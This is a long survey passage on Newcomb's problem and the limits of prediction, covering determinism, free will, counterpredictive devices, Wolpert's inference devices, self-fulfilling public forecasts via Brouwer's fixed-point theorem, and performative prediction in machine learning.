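So far the predictor's accuracy has been assumed without explanation. One possible explanation is determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If the world is deterministic, a predictor could in principle calculate the choice from an earlier state of the world.

The two readings correspond to two ways of altering a deterministic world. Gallow explains that standard theories imply either that a law of nature would have been broken if the agent had chosen differently, or that the universe would have started differently. If Ann takes both boxes and her past stays fixed, something must have happened that the laws did not allow, and the predictor errs because it calculated what they did allow. If the laws hold, her past was different, and the predictor calculated correctly from that past. Gallow finds both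 consequences unwelcome and develops a theory of conditionals meant to avoid them.

Determinism also creates a difficulty for two-boxers. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) asks whether someone who cares only about speaking the truth, and is confident that a certain deterministic theory is true, must say "yes" when asked whether it is. He also asks whether one must take both boxes in a problem like Newcomb's. Causal decision theorists would like to answer yes to both questions. On Fusco's account of Elga's challenge, no single way of supposing that an agent acts differently can give the right answer in a bet on whether the deterministic laws are true and also recommend two-boxing when the payoffs depend on whether those same laws are true. Two-boxers who keep the past fixed therefore cannot adopt that reading by default, because it gives an answer they would reject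 in at least one of the two cases.

Other writers have thought that perfect prediction needs causes that run backwards in time. J. L. Mackie thought one-boxing would be justified if the choice caused the earlier forecast, which then caused the predictor to fill the box. If the agent's earlier character determines the choice, Mackie thought it pointless to ask what the agent should do. Neal notes that Mackie softened this claim for cases where character does not rigidly determine the choice. Mackie concluded that the problem as people intend it is "of a kind that simply cannot occur".

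Perfect accuracy doesn't require backward causation, however. A forecast can match a choice because both depend on the agent's earlier state, just as two clocks can agree all day because someone set them together that morning. According to Neal, J. H. Schmidt argued in 1998 that a Newcomb problem with a highly accurate predictor is best seen as involving backward causation. Neal points out that Schmidt's own scenario contains none in the ordinary sense. The scenario also gives the player only one minute to decide. Neal adds that if Schmidt's argument needed that limit, Schmidt's paper would refute itself, because it clearly took longer than a minute to write.

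Craig argues that God can know the future without backward causation. Ann's choice makes the sentence "Ann will take one box" true, and God knows every true sentence. The link between an event and a truth about it is not causal. This may explain how an omniscient God knows the future, but a predictor that has to learn things needs some way to find out which sentences are true.

If the choice caused the forecast, CDT would recommend one-boxing too, as it does when the agent suspects a trick. Nozick also favoured one-boxing against a predictor who looks into the future.

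### The objection from free choice

Another worry is that a perfect predictor leaves the agent nothing to decide. Craig quotes Don Locke, who argued that once an infallible predictor has made its forecast, the agent cannot choose differently, just as the predictor cannot go back and change the forecast. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit thought that such a predictor would show free choice to be an illusion, but that we have to act as if we had it. George Schlesinger concluded instead that no infallible predictor can exist. The novelist Isaac Asimov would have taken both boxes as a gesture in favour of free will, while expecting the opaque one to be empty.

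A quick version of the worry rests on confusing what an agent will not do with what the agent cannot do. If Ann sees Bob sitting, then Bob must be sitting, but it doesn't follow that he is unable to stand up. Similarly, Craig insists that a correct forecast shows that the agent will not choose otherwise, not that the agent could not. Craig quotes James Cargile, who says that the player is free but "just cannot escape being 'seen'".

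Locke's version is harder to answer because the forecast is in the past. The agent can't change it, and it can't be wrong, so it seems the agent can't change the choice either. A similar argument applies to every act in a deterministic world, even without a predictor, because the past and the laws of nature already imply the act. Compatibilists, who hold that freedom and determinism can both be real, reply that a choice is free when it comes from the agent's own wishes and reasoning. Ann compared the boxes, preferred one and acted on her preference, and she would have taken both if she had preferred to.

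The narrator of Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991) takes this attitude cheerfully. Crossing a plain, the narrator reaches what looks like a giant mirror but touches flesh. It belongs to an exact double, reversed left to right, who moves whenever the narrator does. The universe must therefore be symmetrical and deterministic. The narrator is glad that no quantum randomness is interfering with the decisions, and even wonders whether having a double means having twice as much power as before.

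Compatibilism does not settle the choice between the boxes. A compatibilist can say that the forecast would have been different if Ann had preferred both boxes, or that a small breach of the laws of nature would have made the forecast wrong. If the compatibilist reply fails, the objection does not favour two-boxing either, because an agent with no choice cannot choose rightly or wrongly.

### Wolpert and Benford's two games

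Wolpert and Benford try to avoid arguments about freedom and causation by using only probabilities. Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's guess. The rules of probability allow two ways of writing the chance that a given choice and a given guess occur together:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations hold for any choice and any guess. Wolpert and Benford turn them into two games by asking who controls which part.

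In the game that leads to one-boxing, the predictor sets P(g | y), the probability of guess g given choice y. A perfect predictor sets it to 1 when the guess matches the choice and to 0 otherwise. The agent sets P(y) and does best by making one-boxing certain, which pays $1,000,000. In the game that leads to two-boxing, the predictor sets P(g) and the agent sets P(y | g), but the agent must use the same probabilities for every guess because the guess is hidden. Taking both boxes is then best for every value of P(g).

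Wolpert and Benford prove that the games are incompatible. Suppose the predictor's guess is right with probability R whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent takes both boxes with probability z.

| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor guesses one-boxing | R(1 − z) | (1 − R)z |
| Predictor guesses two-boxing | (1 − R)(1 − z) | Rz |

If the choice is independent of the guess, the ratio of two-boxing to one-boxing must be the same in both rows:

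(1 − R)z / R(1 − z) = Rz / (1 − R)(1 − z)

When z is neither 0 nor 1, it cancels out and leaves (1 − R)² = R², so R must be 1/2. The two-boxer's game lets the agent pick any z and keep the choice independent of the guess, but the agent cannot do this if the predictor is more accurate than that. This is as true at R = 0.6 as at R = 1, which is why Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a "red herring".

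The proof has two exceptions, z = 0 and z = 1, which are one-boxing and two-boxing. So this conflict affects only agents who randomise, and Nozick had given a separate rule for them. For agents who don't randomise, Wolpert and Benford rely on a different conflict. Against a perfect predictor, choosing z also settles P(g), but the two-boxer's game leaves P(g) to the predictor. However, the equations do not determine whether P(g) would have been different if the agent had chosen differently, which is the old question about the two readings.

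Neal rightly objects that the two-boxer's game discards the predictor's skill. If the choice is independent of the guess, the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers is P(g = one-boxing), and its accuracy about two-boxers is 1 minus that number. A predictor that guesses "one-box" 80 per cent of the time is right about 80 per cent of one-boxers and 20 per cent of two-boxers. The two figures always add up to 100 per cent, so if the predictor's accuracy is above 50 per cent for one group, it is below 50 per cent for the other.

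Two-boxers don't need this game anyway. Neal, citing Lewis, points out that CDT does not condition on the act. An agent can therefore be certain that the opaque box is full if they one-box and empty if they two-box, and still compare the two acts using a single probability that the box is full.

Wolpert and Benford regard it as an advantage that their analysis does not depend on time. The mathematics stays the same if the being makes its "prediction" after the agent chooses, or even by watching the agent choose. Under CDT that would be a different problem, because the agent's choice would then cause the box to be full or empty.

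## The view that no predictor inside the world can always be right

Since the 1950s, several philosophers and scientists have argued that a perfect predictor could not exist, at least not as part of the world it predicts. Most of them grant the predictor complete knowledge and as much computing power as it needs, then describe something it must still get wrong.

### The box with two lights

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. The box is a counterpredictive device, meaning a person or machine that does the opposite of any prediction it receives about itself.

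The box flashes red if the prediction is "green" and green if the prediction is "red", so neither prediction is correct. The box has no fixed point, like the agent in the opening section who does the opposite of what the predictor predicts.

A few lines of computer code could do the same job, and nothing about the box is random. This creates a puzzle about determinism. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future. Such an intelligence, living in a deterministic world, should be able to predict what the box will do. But if it has to enter its prediction into the box, the prediction will be wrong.

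Thinking further ahead doesn't help the predictor, because the box responds to the final entry, however often the predictor changes it. If the predictor foresees that entering "green" would make the box flash red, and switches to "red", the box flashes green. Once it has entered "red", the predictor can be quite sure that the green light will flash, but it can't enter "green" without making that false.

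A bystander who sees "red" go into the box can write down "green" and be right, so the box is unpredictable only for whoever has to supply its input.

### An avoider who is told nothing

A predictor can be right about the box if it keeps its prediction secret. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a person who works out the prediction independently and then defies it, so secrecy does not help.

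Suppose Ann, standing in front of Newcomb's boxes, cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about the money. She knows all the data the predictor used, and she has a computer that can derive whatever follows from them before she has to choose. Scriven's proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the data imply that Ann will one-box, and that this is true.
2. Ann has the same data, so she can work out that the predictor expects her to one-box.
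3. She wants to prove the predictor wrong, so she takes both boxes.
4. It is therefore false that she will one-box, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning rules out a true prediction of two-boxing. Scriven concludes that the data imply either a false prediction or none at all. Keeping the prediction secret does not avoid this, since "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not".

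Scriven considers several ways Ann might still be predicted. The predictor might guess correctly, but it would have no grounds for confidence in its guess. A third person might predict both Ann and the predictor, but if Ann knew what that person knew, she could defeat their prediction instead. However, an avoider with n options can be sure of defeating at most n − 1 predictors at once, because n predictors could together name every option.

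The predictor might also know something that Ann doesn't. Scriven grants that this would make her predictable, but compares the situation with Gödel's theorem in logic. Gödel showed that every system of a certain kind leaves some formula unproved. A stronger system of that kind can prove that formula, but leaves another unproved. Similarly, Scriven argues, each addition to the predictor's knowledge makes new predictions possible and creates new ones that are impossible.

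But if the world is deterministic, a full description of the past, together with the laws of nature, correctly implies what Ann will do. It follows from the proof that Ann can't both have all these data and work out their consequences in time. Scriven rejects the idea that determinism means predictability. Ann's choice has a cause, and people may be able to explain the choice afterwards, but they could not have known it in advance.

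### Who finishes calculating first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson traced the trouble to Scriven's assumption that the predictor and Ann can both finish their calculations when each is working against the other. (This is the David Lewis who later gave the version of CDT described in the opening section.) The predictor's failure is significant only if it has enough computing power to finish its calculation, and Ann can defy the prediction only if she has enough to finish copying that calculation.

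The amount each needs depends on what the other has. The predictor has to foresee the result of Ann's calculations, and Ann is calculating what the predictor will conclude. Suppose that each needs at least one more step than the other can perform. If the predictor has p steps and Ann has a steps, both can finish only if

p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1

Together these give p ≥ p + 2, which no number satisfies.

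| Predictor's steps | Ann's steps | Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1,000 | The predictor | The prediction is right, because Ann can't work it out in time |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | Ann | The predictor can only guess, and Ann can copy and defy the guess |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither | Both are guessing, and either may be lucky |

Other requirements would be compatible. If each needed only 500 steps plus half of what the other had, both could finish with 1,000. Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race, in which two countries may or may not be able to find levels of armament that satisfy both. They see no reason to think that a predictor and an avoider can both have enough, and a good reason to deny it, since Scriven's contradiction would follow if both could.

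Lewis and Richardson concede that for every predictor there is some possible avoider it can't predict. But for every avoider there is also some possible predictor that can predict it. Scriven needs a single avoider that no predictor could predict, and this doesn't follow from the concession, just as there is no largest number even though every number has a larger one.

Scriven could try to supply such an avoider by letting Ann postpone her choice until she has finished calculating, however long that takes. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then take as long as it needs too. If either finished, the other would eventually finish as well, and the contradiction would return. So neither would ever finish, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

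This reply to Scriven is convincing, but it does little to support the possibility of a predictor that is right about everybody, since any predictor limited to a finite amount of computation could meet an avoider capable of more. The reply also doesn't help against the box with two lights. Someone gives the box the prediction, so it doesn't need to calculate anything, and it can work at any speed as long as the prediction arrives in time.

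### Predictions as events in the world

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the debate in 2010 by distinguishing external predictors from embedded ones. An external predictor observes the universe from outside, while an embedded predictor is part of the universe, so its prediction is an event within it. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács lists the three conditions that Rummens and Cuypers think necessary for the paradox: the predictor must be embedded, the predicted system must learn the prediction, and the system must then act against it.

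An external observer can succeed where an embedded predictor fails because the observer has an extra variable to set. Let P be the colour that the embedded predictor enters and A the colour that the box flashes. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws fix both. If the predictor enters "red" whenever it can't find a consistent answer, then P is red and A is green. An external observer can form its own prediction, P*, and set it to green, because nothing in the world reacts to P*. The embedded predictor succeeds only if P = A, but P and A are already fixed at different values.

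Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor inside the world ends up having to predict itself. In Takács's account, once a system gains information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor must foresee its own behaviour to foresee the system's. Popper used Gödel's theorem to argue that it can't, and concluded that the universe as a whole is not deterministic. The box is a counterexample to that last step, since it obeys deterministic laws and still makes any prediction it is fed false.

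Donald MacKay applied the idea to people. Suppose Peter's brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and a computer calculates from the brain's present state, S, that he will do P. Learning something physically changes the brain, so if Peter reads the prediction, his brain enters a new state, S′, which includes his knowledge of it. The correct calculation would have to start from S′ and might give a different result.

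MacKay's argument shows that a prediction calculated without allowing for its own effect is not guaranteed to stay correct once the person learns it. Takács concludes that nobody can predict their own decisions, which is too strong, because starting from S′ might give the same result as before, as when someone reads that they will eat lunch and then eats it.

### What an embedded predictor could know

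Ismael questions the assumption that determinism makes an embedded predictor possible. The laws determine the future only from the total state of the world, which a predictor inside the world can't know. However many facts it collects, something else might interfere. In Newton's physics, any list of past events is compatible with more than one future, because one can always add another object whose force changes what happens next. The list fixes the future only if it includes the fact that nothing has been left out.

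Relativity makes the limit precise. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, and nothing travels faster. To be certain what the box will do one second from now, a predictor beside it would need to know about everything within 300,000 kilometres, since a signal from anywhere in that region could reach the box in time. But a signal from the edge of the region takes the whole second to arrive, so the predictor would receive the last relevant fact only as the light flashes, too late to enter a prediction.

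Ismael compares a predictor with complete knowledge to a time traveller who sets out to kill their own grandfather before their father is conceived. Both would bring information about the future to something that can prevent that future. Either story is consistent only if an accident intervenes, such as a jammed gun or a faulty light. Ordinary deterministic physics doesn't need such accidents, because the information never becomes available early enough.

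This explains why an embedded predictor can't be absolutely certain, but not why the machine always defeats the prediction entered into it. A predictor doesn't need to know the total state of the world to predict what a robust machine will do. In Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, the machine could flash green whenever a lever is within a certain range, so small gaps in the predictor's knowledge would make no difference. A bystander with ordinary knowledge can predict the machine almost every time, while the person entering the prediction fails every time.

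Ismael also argues that when every causal route from the past to the flash passes through the prediction, the prediction interferes with the thing it describes. In a tighter example, someone asks a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Either answer makes the other one correct, even though the computer has complete information about the outside world. Such interference is negligible in forecasts of tides or Oscar winners, but it matters in elections and stock markets, where people respond to predictions about one another.

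### Whether the impossibility needs an explanation

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the puzzle can be resolved without relativity. The sentence "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you have heard this, you won't" is contradictory. So is the story in which a predictor gives the box a correct prediction and the box then makes it false. Garrett and Joaquin conclude that the story gives no reason to deny that an embedded predictor with complete knowledge could exist. They add that the puzzle doesn't depend on determinism either, because the same contradiction arises if a being receives information from the future and passes it on.

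Dorst agrees that the combination is logically impossible but would still prefer an explanation. Mathematicians who have proved a theorem often look for another proof that shows why it is true, although some theorems may have no such proof. Dorst also asks the reader to imagine being the predictor. If there is a counterpredictive device in your future, you can't both know the laws and the initial conditions now and calculate correctly from them. It seems mysterious that something that hasn't happened yet could prevent you from knowing these things today.

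Dorst sees three possible explanations. An embedded predictor might be unable to know the state of the world, unable to calculate what follows from it, or unable to know the laws. Richard Boyd suggested that the laws might define a function that no computer can calculate, but Dorst points out that this would not cover worlds with simpler laws. He defends the third explanation with the Humean view of laws, on which laws are patterns in everything that ever happens.

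On that view, whether something is a law depends on the whole history of the world, just as whether *Hamlet* is a tragedy depends on the whole play, including the last act. Laws do not guide events. They depend partly on what the device will do, so it is less surprising that nobody can know them all before it acts. On the rival view, the laws exist now and guide events, so it is hard to see what would stop a predictor from learning them.

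The argument assumes that the predictor enters what it believes. With the original box, the predictor could know all the laws, foresee that it will enter "red", and expect green. It could therefore know the truth even though the box prevents it from stating the truth. This reply would not work against a device that was wired to the predictor's memory instead of a keypad and flashed red whenever the memory contained "green". The memory could not contain a true forecast of the flash beforehand. Garrett and Joaquin could still answer that a correct belief that makes itself incorrect is just another contradiction. Neither side thinks a perfect predictor could beat the device, so their dispute is more about the nature of laws than the limits of prediction.

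### The comparison with the halting problem

Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Alan Turing's work on computers. Some programs finish and others run for ever, such as one that tries to print the final digit of pi (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish, and Turing proved that no procedure can always do this correctly.

Suppose a program, H, could always correctly predict whether any given program will halt. A programmer could then write a program, D, that contains a copy of H and uses it to predict whether D itself will halt. D runs for ever if H's answer is "yes" and stops if it is "no". Either way H is wrong about D, so H can't always be right.

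D is more like Scriven's avoider than like the box, because it calculates the prediction itself instead of being told it. Takács reports that Gijsbers therefore denies that the predictor has to be embedded or has to reveal anything. An external predictor that used H would also be wrong about D, provided that the universe contains something able to run D, because running H outside the universe gives the same result.

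Rummens replied that some versions of the paradox involve nothing uncomputable. He is right about the box, because anyone who knows what the predictor will enter, perhaps "red" by default, can quickly work out the flash. Gijsbers's argument does hold for external predictors that rely on a method someone in the world could copy. It would not apply to a God who simply knows every truth, like the one in Craig's discussion of Newcomb's problem, because such a God uses no such method.

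Turing's result also depends on programs that may run forever, whereas real choices have deadlines. *Free Agency and Determinism* describes how the physicist Seth Lloyd dealt with this. Lloyd treated agents as programs that answer "yes" or "no" or never reach an answer, and showed that no program could predict all of them. If every agent has to decide within a time T, a predictor can succeed by running each agent's program for that long. But any general method will sometimes take longer than T, so it can't always give its forecast before the agent decides. This is close to Lewis and Richardson's result, since a predictor can succeed if it has more computing time than the agent.

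Ismael thinks Lloyd's appeal to computing is unnecessary, because even an agent who could simulate their own decision instantly could look at the result and do something else. This argument applies only to agents who see the result, while Lloyd's limit also applies to predictors who don't reveal their results.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The most general impossibility results come from David Wolpert, who also wrote about Newcomb's problem with Benford. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, makes almost no assumptions about physics or about how a predictor works. Let U be the set of all histories the universe could have. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

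- X(u) describes how someone sets the device up in history u, including the question they ask it.
- Y(u) is the device's conclusion in that history, either +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

Let Γ(u) be some fact about the history, such as whether Ann one-boxes or two-boxes. The device infers Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In every history with X(u) = x, the device must have

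Y(u) = +1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not.

To infer Ann's choice, for example, a device needs one setup that guarantees the right answer to "Will Ann one-box?" and another for "Will Ann two-box?"

Wolpert's first result is that every device fails to infer something. The proof defines Γ(u) as −Y(u), the opposite of the device's conclusion, and the device has to answer whether Γ is +1. The true answer is "yes" exactly when the device answers "no". A correct device would need Y(u) = −Y(u), which neither +1 nor −1 satisfies. Scientific American compares the proof to the liar's paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is false."

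The question can be disguised as one about ordinary physics. In a deterministic universe, the laws fix which states at one o'clock follow from the states in which the device displays "yes" at noon. If the device is asked at noon whether the universe will be outside that set of one o'clock states, it can't answer correctly, even if its programmer has stored the correct answer in its memory. More computing power does not help, and the result also holds for devices that record the past.

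Wolpert's second result concerns two devices that are independent, in the sense that every setup of one can occur in the same history as every setup of the other. Two such devices can't both infer each other's conclusions. Suppose they could:

1. The first device has a setup that makes its conclusion match the second's, so Y₁ = Y₂.
2. The second device has a setup that makes its conclusion the opposite of the first's, so Y₂ = −Y₁.
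3. Because the devices are independent, some history contains both setups.
4. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

Wolpert illustrates this with a grid. Each square holds a purple particle and a yellow one, and each particle spins up or down. Choosing a row sets up one device, whose conclusion is the purple spin. Choosing a column sets up the other, whose conclusion is the yellow spin. For the purple device to infer the yellow one, there must be a row in which the two spins always match and another in which they always differ. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, there must be two such columns. But the matching row would cross the differing column at some square, where the spins would have to both match and differ.

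Wolpert also proves, without assuming independence, that no two devices can each work out what the other would conclude under every possible setup.

These theorems are about whether predictors can be guaranteed to be right. The second theorem shows that two independent predictors can't each be right about the other in every possible case. They could still be right every time anyone actually consults them, as long as nobody happens to use the clashing setups together.

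Wolpert also proves that for every fact that can vary between histories, some device infers it. As with Lewis and Richardson's avoiders, every device fails to infer some fact, but there is no fact that every device fails to infer. The device that infers a given fact may still be impossible to build, because in Wolpert's theory a device is only a pair of functions, and the laws of physics might not allow a machine that matches them.

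### The conditions for a perfect predictor

Newcomb's predictor has a much easier task than Laplace's intelligence, which must answer every question about the universe. The predictor only has to foresee whether one person will take one box or two. Wolpert's first theorem does not rule this out, provided that the person's choice is not the opposite of the predictor's conclusion.

The simplest way to meet that condition is to keep the person from learning the forecast. Sealing the box may not be enough, because a million dollars in $100 notes weighs about ten kilograms, and anyone who can lift the box can tell what the predictor forecast. The person must also be unable to repeat the predictor's calculation, because they lack the data, computing power or time. Ordinary people can't repeat it, but a computer program with a copy of the predictor and more computing power could.

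Scriven describes an exception in which someone determined to avoid prediction can still be predicted. Suppose Ann believes that the predictor has only her school records, which suggest that she will one-box, and she takes both boxes to prove it wrong. If the predictor also knows how contrary she is and what she believes about its data, it can foresee that she will take both. It succeeds because she is acting against a one-box prediction that it never made.

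A predictor may be able to reveal its forecast and still be right if the person who hears it does not want to defy it, since some predictions come true even when announced.

A predictor that may decline to make a forecast can also avoid ever being wrong by staying silent about anyone who could defy it, but it would not have an answer for everyone. Nozick's rule for agents who randomise has a similar effect, because the predictor does not have to foresee the random outcome.

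Ismael's limit applies to an embedded predictor even if the agent cooperates fully. A predictor on Monday cannot have information about everything that might reach Ann by Tuesday. Even if it judged the chance of a relevant surprise to be one in a billion, and was right about everyone it ever met, its forecast would still depend on nothing unexpected reaching her before then.

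## The view that a prediction can be announced and still be right

The box with two lights defeats every prediction entered into it, but most people don't respond to predictions that way. Some voters change their minds after reading an election forecast, but few vote just to make the forecast wrong. A forecaster who knew how people would respond might therefore be able to publish a figure that allows for their response and turns out to be right.

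Economists debated whether a public prediction could be right long before Newcomb's problem appeared. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a modern example. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. The service could correct its forecast, but drivers would react to the correction too, and so on without end.

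Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied forecasts of prices, and Herbert Simon's paper studied forecasts of elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. Both papers concluded that some public prediction will come true as long as people's response varies continuously with the prediction.

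### The fixed-point theorem

Let p be the share of the vote that a published forecast predicts for a candidate, and f(p) the share she gets once people have read it. The forecast is right when f(p) = p. The function f is continuous if a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result.

Both papers relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Let K be a non-empty set of points in n-dimensional space that is bounded, includes its own boundary, and contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then every continuous function from K to K has a fixed point. For a single vote share, K is the interval from 0 to 1, and the proof is short:

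1. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast.
2. The result can't be below 0, so g(0) is at least 0.
3. The result can't be above 1, so g(1) is at most 0.
4. Since g is continuous, it must equal 0 at some p between 0 and 1.
5. At that p, f(p) = p.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the same argument with a drawing. Anyone who draws a line from the left side of a square to the right side, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, has to touch the diagonal.

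Simon was interested in two kinds of response. In a bandwagon effect, voters move towards the candidate who is ahead, as in f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecast is right when

p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so 0.5p = 0.3 and p = 0.6

In an underdog effect, voters move towards the candidate who is behind, as in f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. The forecast is right when

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.533

| Published forecast | Result with the bandwagon effect | Result with the underdog effect |
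|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 53.3% | 56.7% | **53.3%** |
| 60% | **60%** | 50% |
| 70% | 65% | 45% |

In these two examples, the endless corrections are harmless because they converge. A forecaster who starts at 40 per cent and keeps replacing the forecast with the result it would produce gets 50, 55 and 57.5 per cent with the bandwagon effect, approaching 60. With the underdog effect, the forecasts are 60, 50, 55 and 52.5 per cent, approaching 53.3.

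The philosopher Roger Buck thought that a public prediction could be correct only if the corrections settled down like this. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood their theorem. A correct forecast can exist even if the corrections never reach it. Suppose that f(p) = 1 − p, so each point added to the forecast lowers the candidate's result by a point. Starting from 40 per cent, the corrections alternate between 60 and 40 forever, but a forecast of 50 per cent would be right.

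### Responses that jump

The theorem does not cover responses that jump. Suppose an opponent starts advertising only if the forecast puts the candidate above 50 per cent. The candidate then gets 40 per cent of the vote, and otherwise gets 60. Any forecast up to 50 per cent is too low, and any forecast above 50 is too high. The graph of f jumps over the diagonal without meeting it, so no forecast is right.

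A jump does not always have this effect. If the opponent started advertising only when the forecast was above 70 per cent, a forecast of 60 would be right.

Jumps are common where people act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools in Wisconsin that predict each student's chance of graduating. Schools often give extra help to students below a cutoff, and in the Wisconsin data the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

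### Votes come in whole numbers

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables, since votes come in whole numbers. The cosmologist Barrow (1998) made a similar objection in *In short*, a letter to a newspaper. Barrow wanted to reconcile Simon's theorem with the arguments of Popper and MacKay against predictions that their subjects learn about, and wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

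The objection is correct, but it matters less in a large electorate. Suppose that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote. The result minus the forecast is at least zero when the forecast is no votes and at most zero when the forecast is all of them. It changes by at most two votes each time the forecast rises by one, so at least one forecast is within one vote of the result it produces.

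A forecast that is off by one vote can still name the wrong winner. In a town of 101 voters with two candidates, suppose that a forecast of k votes for one of them produces 101 − k. A forecast of 50 then produces 51, and a forecast of 51 produces 50. If there is only one voter, a forecast that is off by one vote is completely wrong. Barrow's objection therefore applies fully to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has to foresee a single choice.

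Aubert also thought the proof redundant, because experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true, and doubted that mathematics alone could show what is possible in society. The theorem adds that a correct forecast always exists under a certain condition, but only observation can show whether voters meet that condition. According to *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, another critique of Simon, the real burden of the proof is "protosociological" rather than mathematical. Simon returned to the subject decades later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

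### What the forecaster has to know

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast. Suppose voters in the bandwagon example respond only half as strongly, so that f(p) = 0.425 + 0.25p. The correct forecast is now about 56.7 per cent. A forecaster who expected the stronger response would publish 60 per cent, and the candidate would get 57.5 per cent.

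Past elections may not show how voters respond to a forecast either. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes how one public forecast can simultaneously attract supporters to the leading candidate, make the candidate's existing supporters complacent, and motivate the opposition. If a market gives a candidate an 85 per cent chance and the candidate loses, the market may have been wrong from the start, or its price may have helped to cause the defeat. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what would have happened without the forecast.

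Palacio-Vera also finds a case where the forecaster needs to know less. In a model where enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and everyone gradually corrects their expectations, behaviour settles at a level that does not depend on their initial beliefs. A forecast of that level eventually comes true even if many people doubted it.

*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) identifies a more basic difficulty by extending Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy whose members trade under uncertainty. Unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. This is consistent with the 1954 theorem, but it shows that the theorem's conditions can fail in such an economy.

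### More than one correct forecast

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual probability is

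f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all correct. The newspaper can make a run unlikely or very likely without publishing anything false. If it publishes 50 per cent, the true figure is 47.6, and repeated corrections bring the forecast down to 10. If it publishes 70, the true figure is 71.8, and repeated corrections bring the forecast up to 90.

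In an extreme case, everyone does exactly what the forecast leads them to expect of others, so f(p) = p and every forecast is correct. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers". Nobody could predict their behaviour privately without knowing what they expect, but if they fully believe a public forecast, their belief makes it true. If they only half believe it, a forecaster who knows this could announce 7/8 while privately expecting 7/16, and only the private forecast would be correct.

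Rewarding accuracy does not ensure that a forecaster will publish a fixed point. Suppose the bandwagon formula, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, gives the probability of some event, and the forecaster pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If forecasts had no effect on events, this rule would reward honesty. Here the expected penalty is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

The honest forecast, 60 per cent, receives an average penalty of 0.24. Announcing that the event is certain lowers the average penalty to 0.2, although the event then has an 80 per cent chance of happening. The forecaster scores better by making the event more predictable than by reporting its probability correctly.

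Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule designed to reward honest forecasts fails in this way for some responses to the forecast, even when there is only one fixed point. For events with two outcomes, if the forecast has a limited effect on the outcome, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. With more than two outcomes, no rule can guarantee this.

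### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers usually assume that a model's predictions do not affect the data. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt dropped that assumption and began the study of "performative prediction". When a bank starts using a new model to predict who will repay loans, for example, applicants may change what they report. If the bank then retrains the model on the new data, applicants may adjust again.

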